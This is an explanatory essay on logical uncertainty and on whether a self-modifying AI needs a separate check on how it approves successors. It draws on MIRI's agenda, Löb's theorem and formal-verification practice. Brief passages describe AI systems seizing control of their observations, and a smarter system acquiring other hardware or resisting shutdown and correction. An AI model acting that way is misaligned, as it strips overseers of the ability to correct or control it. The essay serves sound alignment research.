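# Reasoning under logical uncertainty as a prerequisite for trustworthy self-modification

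## Logical uncertainty, successors and the claim at issue

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who has a program's complete code and understands every line may still not know what the program will print, because working that out takes more computation than they can do. Mathematicians are in this position with open conjectures, and so is anyone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. Some recent authors call it computational uncertainty. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, Levine (2026) describes a practical case, in which an agent that encounters an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about the program's behavior well before it has a proof.

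Logical uncertainty matters especially for machines that can rewrite their own code or write the code of a successor that will take over their work. Such a machine has to decide whether to run a program based on reasoning about it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made this decision a central problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

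### A known machine with an unknown exit

Soares and Fallenstein introduce logical uncertainty with a black box that has one entrance and two exits. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate chain of ramps, levers and weights that carries a ball from the entrance to one of the exits. A person who does not know which machine is in the box has empirical uncertainty about where the ball will come out. A person with the full blueprint knows which machine it is and how each part works, and could in principle trace the ball's path. If the machine is too complicated for them to do this in practice, their remaining uncertainty about the exit is logical uncertainty.

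Thinking longer can reduce our uncertainty about what follows from what we know, but not our uncertainty about facts we haven't observed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer whose algorithm we know. If its output depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin. If the output depends on a distant digit of π, we can calculate it without observing anything. In most real situations, we are unsure both how the world is and what that would imply.

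Dropping a ball into the known machine is a quick way to find out what the machine does with it. This works for toys, but it is much less attractive when the machine is a capable agent, because running the test means switching the agent on.

### Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Probability is the obvious tool for any kind of doubt, but the standard theory cannot represent the uncertainty of the person with the blueprint. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so nobody may be surer of a claim than of something that follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this law to mathematical claims. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so any truth of arithmetic implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, it implies every falsehood,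 including 1 + 1 = 3, so its probability must be 0. The theory therefore permits only the answers 0 and 1, although the sensible answer for someone who has not computed the digit is about 10%.

A reasoner that always had the right one of those two answers would be logically omniscient, meaning it would know every logical consequence of what it believes. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces this problem to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who identified it in formal systems for reasoning about knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues credit I. J. Good with recognizing a form of this problem in probability theory by 1950.

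Dropping the assumption undermines ordinary learning from evidence. A Bayesian reasoner compares hypotheses by how probable each one made the observation. Suppose the box holds either machine 1 or machine 2, and the ball comes out on the left. If the reasoner cannot work out where machine 1 would have sent the ball, it cannot tell how strongly the observation supports machine 1. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, compare this to not knowing where to put the weights on a pair of scales. The classical defence of probability theory is that a reasoner who obeys its laws can never accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Demski and Garrabrant also note that a reasoner who has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs loses that protection against anyone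 who has worked out a few more of them.

So a limited reasoner needs other standards, and two matter most for what follows. The simpler is calibration, a match between stated probabilities and frequencies. A reasoner is well calibrated at 80% if it gives that probability to each of a hundred claims about what various programs will output, and about eighty prove true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time. Nobody should rely on that reasoner's probabilities.

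A reasoner is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability and respect the logical relations between sentences. For example, if prg is a program, at most one of the claims prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1 can be true. Probabilities of 60% and 30% respect this relation, while 60% and 70% violate it, which one can tell without running prg. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that demanding coherence only in the long run is too weak, because a reasoner could then assign 100% to both claims until the computation finished. Demanding complete coherence at every moment is too strong, because it requires logical omniscience. One can ask a limited reasoner to approximate coherence by respecting the relations it has already noticed.

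Neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other. A reasoner that assigns 50% to each of fifty theorems and fifty contradictions is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the claims are true, but it is incoherent, because every theorem should have probability 1. A reasoner that assigns 95% to "odd" and 5% to "even" for each digit of π is coherent on each pair but badly wrong about the frequencies.

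### Successors and the Vingean principle

A successor is either the agent that exists after a self-modification or a new agent that the first one builds. Demski and Garrabrant defend using one word for both by arguing that an agent inside the world has no privileged access to its own future, so it has to reason about its later self as another part of the environment.

When the parent makes its decision, it has the successor's code, which it may well have written. It can be unsure about the world in which the successor will act, and that uncertainty is empirical. It also doesn't know what will happen if it runs the program, just as someone holding the blueprint doesn't know the exit chute. This uncertainty is logical, because the parent already has all the code but has not worked out what the code will do.

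Some of the difficulty is a matter of principle. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call a program good if, given the input 0, it halts and outputs 1. They prove that no checking procedure can always finish and approve a replacement exactly when it improves on the current program, even with both programs in full view. The proof starts from a current program that outputs 0 and constructs a candidate that runs the checker on the candidate's own code. The candidate then outputs 0 if the checker approves it and 1 if the checker rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way. A classical theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The result still holds if the checker may flip coins and err up to a third of the time.

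This result is easy to overstate. The troublesome candidate exists only to defeat the checker, and a parent will usually run short of time long before it meets one. A checker that rejects every update it cannot settle will never approve a bad one, though it will also miss good ones. Moser and colleagues describe this part of their work as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about which properties of programs a computer can decide. They also show that guarantees return once the running time and the number of candidates are capped, but these guarantees cover only the score measured under the cap. The theorem does establish that no general method can determine a program's merits from its code.

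Even when programs are well behaved, a parent cannot foresee everything a smarter successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a parent could compute all of its successor's choices in advance, it could act on them itself. The successor would then be no smarter, and the parent would gain no intelligence by building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents more intelligent than they are. The parent therefore has to judge a smarter successor by its general properties, because it cannot check what the successor would do in each situation.

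People already draw conclusions about machines whose exact actions they cannot predict. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and they justifiably concluded from this that its moves would be aimed at winning and effective. Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which someone visiting a new city plans the driving route beforehand but not each step, trusting their later self to manage the details.

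Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of judgement Vingean reflection. In formal work on it, researchers restrict the parent to general statements about its successor's actions, such as "whatever action the successor takes, the action will meet this condition", and do not give it a list of those actions.

Logical omniscience makes trust of this sort impossible to describe. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, believing that its future self will act rationally amounts to believing that it will follow one particular policy, which the reasoner can predict now. Trusting an agent then becomes the same as predicting it. According to MIRI's *New report*, a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares concludes that expected-utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect the Vingean principle, and that theoretical work on self-improvement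 should look for models that do.

### The claim in the MIRI agenda

Soares and Fallenstein doubt that people will specify a superintelligent system directly. They think people are more likely to build a generally intelligent system that then improves itself or builds something better. The reliability of the final system would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about the changes it was making. An agent that reasons reliably under logical uncertainty may have a general ability to identify good plans, but they hold that some plans strain this ability more than others. They compare verifying a drone with verifying an artificial general. Current program verification methods could establish that a drone follows certain rules of engagement, but verifying a general that has to run a whole war is a different problem, because the general has far more freedom and will come up with strategies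 that nobody thought of.

The claim appears in a footnote to this discussion. Soares and Fallenstein grant that an agent which reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about constructing successors, but argue that, because human reasoning is fallible and so much depends on this step, "it seems prudent to verify the agent's reasoning methods in this scenario specifically". In the main text, they also propose that formal logic is a good place to begin. A reader can accept any one of these three assertions without accepting the others.

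The claim that perfect reasoning would suffice is conditional, and neither author suggests that anyone will build a perfect reasoner. The claim is also only about reasoning. An agent with flawless logic and harmful goals would build successors that served those goals very well, which is why the agenda treats specifying goals as a separate problem.

The appeal to human fallibility concerns the designers, who may wrongly believe that they have built a good general reasoner. Their mistake could pass into everything the agent goes on to build. The authors therefore want to verify how the first agent reasons about successors, rather than have people inspect each successor as it arrives. The word "prudent" makes a much weaker claim than that self-modification must go wrong without the check, and a fair assessment should hold the footnote to that weaker claim.

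The case for formal logic rests on an analogy with engineering. People often turn to formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein expect that an artificial agent facing a dangerous self-modification might need something similar, even if most of its thinking were looser and probabilistic. They offer proof as a model of high-confidence abstract reasoning, though MIRI concedes in its summary of the later paper that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Löb's theorem also creates a serious difficulty for the model, concerning whether one prover can rely on the proofs of another just as strong.

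Some critics of the claim hold that general competence is enough and that a separate check on reasoning about successors adds little. Others would use probability instead of proof from the start, which work on logical induction makes it possible to attempt. Much current engineering relies on testing successors, as with the self-editing coding agents that Wang, Piękos and colleagues study in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, but they find that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Still other critics agree that the theory would be useful but think it can wait.

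## The case that a perfect reasoner needs no special check

Soares and Fallenstein grant in one sentence, without argument, that a perfect reasoner under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. The missing argument is short, but anyone who thinks general competence makes a separate check unnecessary needs some version of it, so it matters which of its steps hold.

### From judging programs to choosing one

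A parent agent builds a successor by choosing a program and running it, and one option is to keep its present code. The parent prefers one program to another because of what will happen once it runs. It therefore judges each program by the expected value of running it, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The outcome of running a program depends partly on the world and partly on what the program does there. Doubt about what known code will do in a given world is logical uncertainty, and a perfect reasoner has the best probabilities for such questions. It therefore has the best estimate of each program's expected value. If it picks the program with the highest estimate, it chooses as well as anyone could with the same information, though bad luck may still lead to a bad outcome.

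The argument applies to successors as it does to any other program. A program that will redesign itself a thousand times has long and complicated consequences, but whether its distant successors behave well is still a question about what some code does.

Soares (2016) later put the general idea in mathematical form in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, his reply to the anonymous reviews of three MIRI papers that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had requested that year. He suggests that the whole problem of AI can be seen as one problem of logical uncertainty. Let f be a function that takes the agent's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the agent takes that action. The agent has to find an action that makes this number large. Building a particular successor is one possible action, so an agent that reasoned perfectly about f would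 already reason perfectly about successors.

### A choice among three designs

Suppose a parent values keeping its present design at 50. It could instead build successor A, worth 100 if it works, or successor B, worth 80 if it works. Either one is worth −1000 if it fails. The parent has studied both programs and estimates a 90% chance that A works and a 99% chance that B works.

| Option | Chance of working | Value if it works | Value if it fails | Expected value |
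|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present design | certain | 50 | none | 50 |
| Build A | 0.9 | 100 | −1000 | −10 |
| Build B | 0.99 | 80 | −1000 | 69.2 |

The parent should build B, but it could also think for longer first. Suppose that further analysis would settle whether A works, and that A's success has no bearing on B's. There is a 90% chance that the analysis shows A works, in which case the parent builds A and gets 100. Otherwise it builds B, which has an expected value of 69.2. The expected value of doing the analysis is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 69.2 = 96.92, before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. The parent should do the analysis if those resources are worth less than 27.72, the difference between 96.92 and 69.2. So a perfect reasoner would examine its successors closely without anyone telling it to, whenever the stakes justified the effort.

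The parent also needs to know how the two designs are related. If they share a component, B might fail only in cases where A fails too. Learning that A fails would then raise B's chance of failure from 1% to 10% and lower B's expected value to −28. In that case, the parent should keep its present design if it learns that A fails, and the analysis yields 95 instead of 96.92.

B beats the present design only if its chance of failure is below about 2.8%, so the decision depends on whether the parent can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk in a program it has not yet run. Because B's code is fixed, B either works or doesn't, and a failure rate has to refer to a group of designs for which the parent has equally good evidence. Suppose the parent gives each of a thousand such designs a 99% chance of working, and 200 of them fail. Building one is then worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 1000 = −136 on average, even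 though the parent's values haven't changed and its arithmetic is correct.

### What "perfect" has to mean

The argument needs the parent to have "the best probabilities", and whether it works depends on what that means.

If "perfect" means logically omniscient, the conclusion follows, but the case is of little interest because it excludes successors smarter than their parent, which are the ones the claim is about. Soares and Fallenstein mention backwards induction, a method from game theory in which one works out what a later player would do at each point and reasons back to the present move. A parent that could do this might still want a successor with better sensors, but by the Vingean principle it could not build one smarter than itself.

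Calling the parent a perfect reasoner could also mean that its probabilities become correct in the limit of unlimited computing time. The argument then fails, because the parent has to choose at some finite time, and a guarantee about the limit doesn't constrain its probabilities at that time. A reviewer of a MIRI paper that proposed a standard of this kind objected that a system could meet the standard and still claim to be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computation. In the example, the parent could put B's risk at 1% this year, build B, and then raise its estimate to 20% next year without violating the guarantee.

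The same reviewer suggested that a system which overlooks some class of patterns could be perfectly safe if it is well calibrated. Soares agreed that insisting on perfection can get in the way of good results, and replied that he saw the research as using simple models to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning.

The reviewer's suggestion is only partly right, because a reasoner can be calibrated over all designs and badly wrong about the ones it selects. Suppose a parent meets equal numbers of designs like A, which fail 10% of the time, and designs like B, which fail 1% of the time, but cannot tell which are riskier. It gives each a 5.5% chance of failure, which is perfectly calibrated across all the designs. If a failure loses 1000, the parent estimates A at 39.5 and B at 20.6, so it keeps its present design, which is worth 50. It misses the gain from B but does no harm.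 If a failure loses 600, the parent estimates A at 61.5 and builds it, but A is really worth only 30.

The remaining possibility is that "the best probabilities" means the best ones attainable with the parent's computing time. The argument then works, and a smarter successor is still possible, for instance one with faster hardware. But the meaning of "best attainable" isn't obvious. For any single yes-or-no question, the best program just prints the right answer, and nobody can tell in advance which program that is. We have to judge a reasoner over a broad class of questions, and one that does best over the class may do poorly on a rare kind of question within it. The reduction therefore requires the parent's probabilities to be the best attainable for the questions that determine the choice of successor.

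If we stipulate that a reasoner is perfect, it follows almost by definition that it needs no special check. The concession in the MIRI agenda is therefore correct but minor, since it doesn't address the worry about fallible designers.

### What would happen if the parent chose otherwise

Good probabilities do not supply the values in the table. Soares and Fallenstein discuss Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, which scores an agent by rewards that depend on what it observes. They expect high-scoring agents to seize control of their own observations, and a perfect reasoner with that goal would choose successors that share it.

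A parent with good goals still has to compare what would happen if it built successor A with what would happen if it built successor B. If the parent is a deterministic program, it will build exactly one successor. Suppose it will build B. Then "the parent builds A" is logically false, like 1 + 1 = 3, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it were true. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals. Soares acknowledges that his function f depends on solving it. He wants a theory of logical uncertainty for finding a good input, and a theory of decisions for picking the right version of "if the agent takes that action".

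The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that the parent builds A, Pr(outcome and A) / Pr(A), gives 0/0 if the parent has worked out that it will build B. Knowing every logical truth doesn't help the parent evaluate A either, because in standard logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first half is true whatever its second half. If the parent won't build A, "if I build A, all goes well" and "if I build A, disaster follows" are both true.

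Demski and Garrabrant show how this can make an agent choose badly with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own code and that of its environment, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

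The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "taking the $5 pays $5, and taking the $10 pays $0". If a proof of it exists, the agent will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10 and anything follows from a falsehood. So a proof of the statement would make it true. The statement is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, an error that more thinking does not correct.

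The same problem can arise if we replace the two bills with a poor successor and a good one. A parent of this design could reject the good successor because of a proof that building it would be disastrous, even though the proof works only because the parent does not build it. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first informative one. It takes the $10 in the simple case, where a proof that isn't misleading is very short. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they do not get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict, while other proofs do. A parent considering a complicated successor may therefore find a misleading proof first.

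Giving the parent some uncertainty about its own choice avoids the division by zero, but the resulting estimates can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is nearly sure it will take the left path, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right then looks terrible, because the agent expects to be malfunctioning if it does. A parent might likewise reject a good successor because it believes only a malfunctioning parent would build that design. Agents can learn better estimates by occasionally taking actions at random, but for a parent this means sometimes building a successor it has reason to fear.

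One of the reviewers thought that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty but not the other way round. Soares disagreed, giving the example of two copies of a deterministic agent that play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each should notice that if it cooperates, the other will too. This requires assigning probabilities to both "the function I am computing outputs cooperate" and its negation, although one of them is logically impossible. Reasoning under logical uncertainty therefore seems necessary for good counterfactual reasoning, but the cosmic-ray example suggests that it is not enough.

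This leaves a gap in the reduction, but the gap affects every decision an agent makes, so it gives little reason to check successors in particular. Demski and Garrabrant also observe that people have no trouble taking the $10, even though nobody can yet explain formally how they do it.

### Why no program can approach the ideal prior

A limited reasoner might still hope to approach perfection by starting with rough probabilities and gradually refining them towards an ideal set. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) described one such ideal in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They wanted a prior, an assignment of probabilities to sentences before any evidence comes in, that would let a reasoner learn general laws from their instances.

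Hutter and colleagues prove that a reasoner can become sure of every general law of the form "every case holds" from its instances if and only if its prior meets two conditions. The Gaifman condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the probability of the law to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all hold. The Cournot condition requires a probability above zero for every sentence that is true in at least one interpretation of a suitable kind.

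After n confirmed cases, the probability of a law is its prior probability divided by the prior probability that the first n cases all hold. The Gaifman condition makes the denominator shrink towards the numerator, and the Cournot condition keeps the numerator above zero, so the ratio approaches 1. For example, a reasoner might give the law "the program stays within its limits at every step" a probability of 10% and otherwise treat each step as the toss of a fair coin. After ten good steps, the probability of the law is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 99%. A reasoner that used only the coin tosses would give the law a probability of zero however many good steps it saw.

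Hutter and colleagues prove that priors meeting both conditions exist. They call their example of an agent using one "fictitious" because many of the operations are incomputable, and they leave open how to approximate them. Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a severe limit on any answer at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report the following year.

Sawin and Demski's result concerns two types of claim. A Π1 claim has the form "for every n, this check succeeds", where each check is a finite calculation, as in "the program never issues a forbidden command". A Π2 claim has the form "for every n there is an m such that this check succeeds", as in "the program eventually answers every request". They proved that if a computable process converges on believing every true Π1 claim, and its limiting probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, it will give arbitrarily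 low probabilities to some short, true Π2 claims.

A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program keeps revising its probability estimates, and its estimate for each sentence converges to a limit. Let S be the Π2 sentence "after every step, there is a later step at which the program's estimate for S is below 1%". If S is false, then from some step onwards the estimate stays at 1% or more, so its limit is at least 1%. But "the estimate stays at 1% or more from that step onwards" is then a true Π1 sentence, so the program's estimate for it converges to 1. Because this sentence contradicts S, coherence requires the limit for S to be 0, which is impossible. S must therefore be true. The estimate for S then falls below 1% infinitely often, so the program ends up giving a true sentence a limiting probability of at most 1%. The same construction works for any threshold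 above zero.

Under the prior of Hutter and colleagues, by contrast, every true check has probability 1 given the axioms of arithmetic. The Gaifman condition then implies that every true Π1 or Π2 claim also has probability 1. No computable process can converge on these probabilities, which is why Soares and Fallenstein report that nobody can computably approximate this prior.

The theorem guarantees only that some true claims get low probabilities, and S is an odd sentence that refers to the program's own estimates. This doesn't imply that a parent would misjudge whether B answers its requests. But a parent whose successor inherits its way of reasoning has to consider claims about estimates like its own, so it can't dismiss sentences like S as irrelevant.

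Giving up coherence creates a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant consider a reasoner that starts with a computable but inconsistent prior and updates on each theorem as it proves it. No computable distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis for the evidence to favour. As the reasoner proves more theorems, its beliefs swing back and forth instead of settling on reasonable estimates. If a parent's estimate of B's risk behaved this way, the parent's choice of successor would depend on when it stopped thinking.

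## The case for checking reasoning about successors separately

Designers cannot know that their agent reasons perfectly, only that it has done well on the questions they examined. It may still go wrong on questions nobody thought to examine. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search for an oscillator design produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this design on a simulated board that had only the features that seemed relevant.

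Such a failure is especially worrying in decisions about successors. An agent makes few of these decisions, so they barely affect its general record, and they are unlike its other decisions. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein points out that a rewrite the agent considers early on must still give the intended results after the agent has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the later agent's resources.

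Mistakes about successors are also hard to undo. People could correct the AI systems of 2014 by shutting them down and changing the code, but Soares and Fallenstein expect that a smarter system might already have acquired other hardware or have reasons to resist. Finally, the errors spread, because if a parent is slightly too lenient in approving changes, a successor that inherits this leniency will apply it to the next design.

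### What a good general record leaves out

Suppose an agent makes a million judgments, of which 100 concern successors, and gets 1% of the others (9,999) wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9999% if it gets all 100 successor judgments right and 1.0099% if it gets them all wrong, a difference of 0.01 percentage points that nobody would notice. Auditors who picked 1,000 of the million judgments at random would have a 90% chance of picking none about successors.

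The example is extreme. An agent that reasons well about a wide range of programs probably has methods that partly carry over to successors, so its general record is some evidence of how well it reasons about them. But the record can't rule out a serious weakness in such a small category. The obvious remedy is to examine the 100 judgments about successors, which is roughly what the MIRI agenda means by verifying the agent's reasoning "in this scenario specifically".

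The designers also learn little from counting successes within that category. They may not know whether approving a successor was right until it has run for a long time. Even 100 correct judgments in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%.

### How the risk grows with each modification

An error rate that would be excellent elsewhere can be far too high for an agent that modifies itself many times. If each of n modifications succeeds with probability p, given that the earlier ones succeeded, then all n succeed with probability pⁿ.

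| Chance that a modification fails | All of 1,000 succeed | All of 1 million succeed | All of 1 billion succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.999 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.99999999 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

Fallenstein considers the case in the last column. She assumes an agent will rewrite itself billions of times, and says that a risk of failure below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of overall success.

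The chance that every modification succeeds depends heavily on how many there are, which nobody knows. If each modification is 99.9% reliable, the probability that ten all succeed is 0.99. This calculation assumes that nobody catches and repairs a failure, so it applies only to changes whose failure would be permanent. Fallenstein similarly thinks an agent could rely on experience for its image-processing programs, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

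Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, proposed handling the long chain with a martingale, a tool from probability theory, instead of mathematical logic. Suppose, for illustration, that a number measures how far an agent's goals have drifted, and that it starts at 1 and is never negative. If no modification raises the number's expected value, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many modifications there are. Fallenstein agreed that this approach permits slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but replied that most steps would still need extremely high confidence. In the illustration, someone has to show that no modification raises the expected drift, including modifications by successors that don't exist yet.

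The computer scientist John Rushby works out a related point for safety-critical software. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes the chance that a program has any serious fault, which we can call f, from the chance q that a faulty program fails on a given occasion. The probability that it gets through n occasions without failing is

(1 − f) + f(1 − q)ⁿ.

An agent's method for approving successors might have a fault that makes it err in each decision with probability q = 1/1,000. If it certainly has this fault, the probability that it makes 1,000 decisions without error is 0.37. If there is only a 1% chance that it has the fault, the probability is 0.994, and it never falls below 0.99 however many decisions follow. For a long chain of modifications, being 99% confident that the method has no serious fault is therefore much better than knowing that it errs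 once in a thousand decisions.

Unlike aircraft software, which can stay the same for years, a successor may replace the approval method. The calculation therefore applies to successors only if a sound method never approves a successor that uses an unsound one.

### Three things one could verify

In the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Steinhardt sketched a way designers could verify a single modification. Before a program replaces the function that chooses its actions, it would prove that from some point onwards the new function always gives higher utility than the old one. Steinhardt agreed that this would be very hard for an arbitrary function, but the program can choose a replacement that is easy to analyse. It might, for example, divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and check the transitions between them. The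 next modification would need a new proof.

Another option is to verify a property of the successor, such as a drone's obedience to its rules of engagement. This covers everything the successor does, but only with respect to that property. An artificial general intelligence has so much freedom that it is hard to list all the properties that matter.

The agenda pursues the third option, which is to verify the method the agent uses to approve successors. According to MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares aim in their later paper to ensure that the first agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein explained the choice in her discussion with Steinhardt. The people who build the first agent cannot analyse the millionth in detail, because it will use design principles they don't understand, and the 999,999th agent, which builds it, will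 be much smarter than they are. But they can argue by induction that if the first agent is safe, and every safe agent builds only safe agents, then the millionth agent is safe too.

The first agent needs the same argument because it can't understand its distant successors either. The crucial premise is that safe agents build only safe agents, and establishing it requires examining how agents approve successors. Löb's theorem raises the further problem of whether an agent can prove this premise about successors that use proofs like its own.

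Soares and Fallenstein also choose their topics partly by what other researchers are doing. They call program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, but leave it out because many people already work on it. They also concentrate on problems that people cannot safely delegate to an AI system. We could ask a capable machine for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, because we understand the ideal it would be approximating. If nobody had developed probability theory, it would be much harder to delegate the task of finding good ways to revise one's confidence. The same concern applies to an agent that has to invent its own standard for approving successors.

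### What flight software can teach

Soares and Fallenstein compare self-modification with autopilot software, citing publications from the US Department of Defense (1985) and the UK Ministry of Defence (1991). Ordinary testing isn't enough for aircraft. According to Rushby's figures, catastrophic failures must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight, and demonstrating this by testing would take about 114,000 years.

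But the aviation industry closes this gap mainly through documented development and testing rather than proofs. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including documenting the requirements, tracing them to the code and measuring how much of the code the tests cover. Rushby finds it puzzling that meeting more of these objectives should make failures rarer by any particular amount. The highest level has only two more objectives than the level below it, yet its permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower. He suggests that the extra work makes us more confident that the software has no serious faults. The comparison is therefore good support for giving the most dangerous decisions extra scrutiny, but weaker support for requiring a formal proof.

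In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser used autopilot software as what he called an "imperfect analogy" to explain Yudkowsky's view that developers have to build for safety from the start. Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique that could make a powerful system built from arbitrary parts safe.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code meets a formal specification. Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, told MIRI that seL4 is very small compared with traditional kernels such as Linux, which has a few million lines of code. The team kept the proof up to date for almost a decade while the requirements, design and code changed, but they made those changes themselves, and the program was small enough for them to understand.

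Rushby describes the limits of this kind of proof. A proof about C code uses a mathematical model of C. It does not show that the compiler and hardware match the model, or that the assumptions about the program's environment are true. Fallenstein accepts a similar limit for self-modifying agents, because a cosmic ray can always hit a transistor. She expects an agent to prove how its code would behave on ideal hardware, and then use error correction and probabilistic reasoning to deal with real hardware.

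Fallenstein also expects such an agent to prove theorems about all of its own parts, though seL4's small size might be a reason to doubt this. Muehlhauser pointed out that formal verification scales badly and takes many hours of human work. Fallenstein replied that a machine would not tire of writing out long proofs, and that people might be able to design one whose intuitions about why code works are easy to turn into proofs. Her reply was a conjecture about future systems, with no working example to support it.

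### Fallible verifiers and flawed specifications

Human designers who are too fallible to build a good reasoner may still be able to verify one, because verification can give them less to get right. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that a person who receives a machine-checked proof needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much shorter than the full proof. The essay concedes that someone can still read these too superficially and come away with unjustified confidence.

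Rushby gives a more quantitative answer, for systems in which a simple backup guards against failures of a complex main system. If the backup is simple enough that it may plausibly have no faults, the chance that both fail is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the backup has a fault. One cannot multiply the two failure rates instead, because a case that defeats the main system is probably hard for the backup too. Suppose an agent's general reasoning wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad successors, and a separate checker has a 1% chance of containing a fault. Then at most 1 in 100,000 bad successors should get past both.

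That calculation applies to bad successors drawn at random. An agent that searches through many designs may keep finding bad ones that its general reasoning wrongly approves, so the first factor could rise towards 1. The risk would still be at most 1%, because a faultless checker rejects bad successors however the agent found them. This is a strong argument for a separate check if the 1% is realistic, but it probably isn't realistic if the same mistaken idea influenced the design of both the agent and the checker.

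A checker can also meet its specification exactly and still be wrong. Rushby describes a February 2005 flight from Hong Kong to London by an Airbus A340 with two fuel-control computers, each with a backup. Both computers reported faults, and one could no longer send commands. The system rated that one as the healthier and put it in charge. It did not switch to the backups because the two computers had not both reported complete failure. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam. According to Rushby, every aircraft incident caused by software has stemmed from flawed requirements rather than from code that failed to implement them. He says developers have to ask whether they proved the right theorems.

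The requirements for a successor are harder to write than those for a fuel system. A programmer in *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, an online discussion, wonders how to specify that a program will not unexpectedly break something elsewhere in the world. The specification would have to cover unknown security flaws in other people's database servers, and no proof checker contains the code of every system the program might affect. Proof does at least narrow the search for problems. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, once code is proven to match its specification, an attacker is left to look for mismatches between the specification and the world.

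Designers might avoid some of this difficulty by requiring only that a successor keep its parent's goals and standard for approving changes. They could state this requirement without describing the whole world, but the successor would also keep any mistakes in those goals or that standard.

### Would a brain emulation need proofs?

In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Steinhardt objected that people predict their own and each other's behaviour tolerably well without proving anything. He had seen no argument for why AI systems should be different, and added that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for all programs. Paul Christiano, whose work on probability and logic Muehlhauser had praised in the post, replied that we still have no formal account of how someone can reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality. Finding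 out how people do this is no less interesting because they can already do it.

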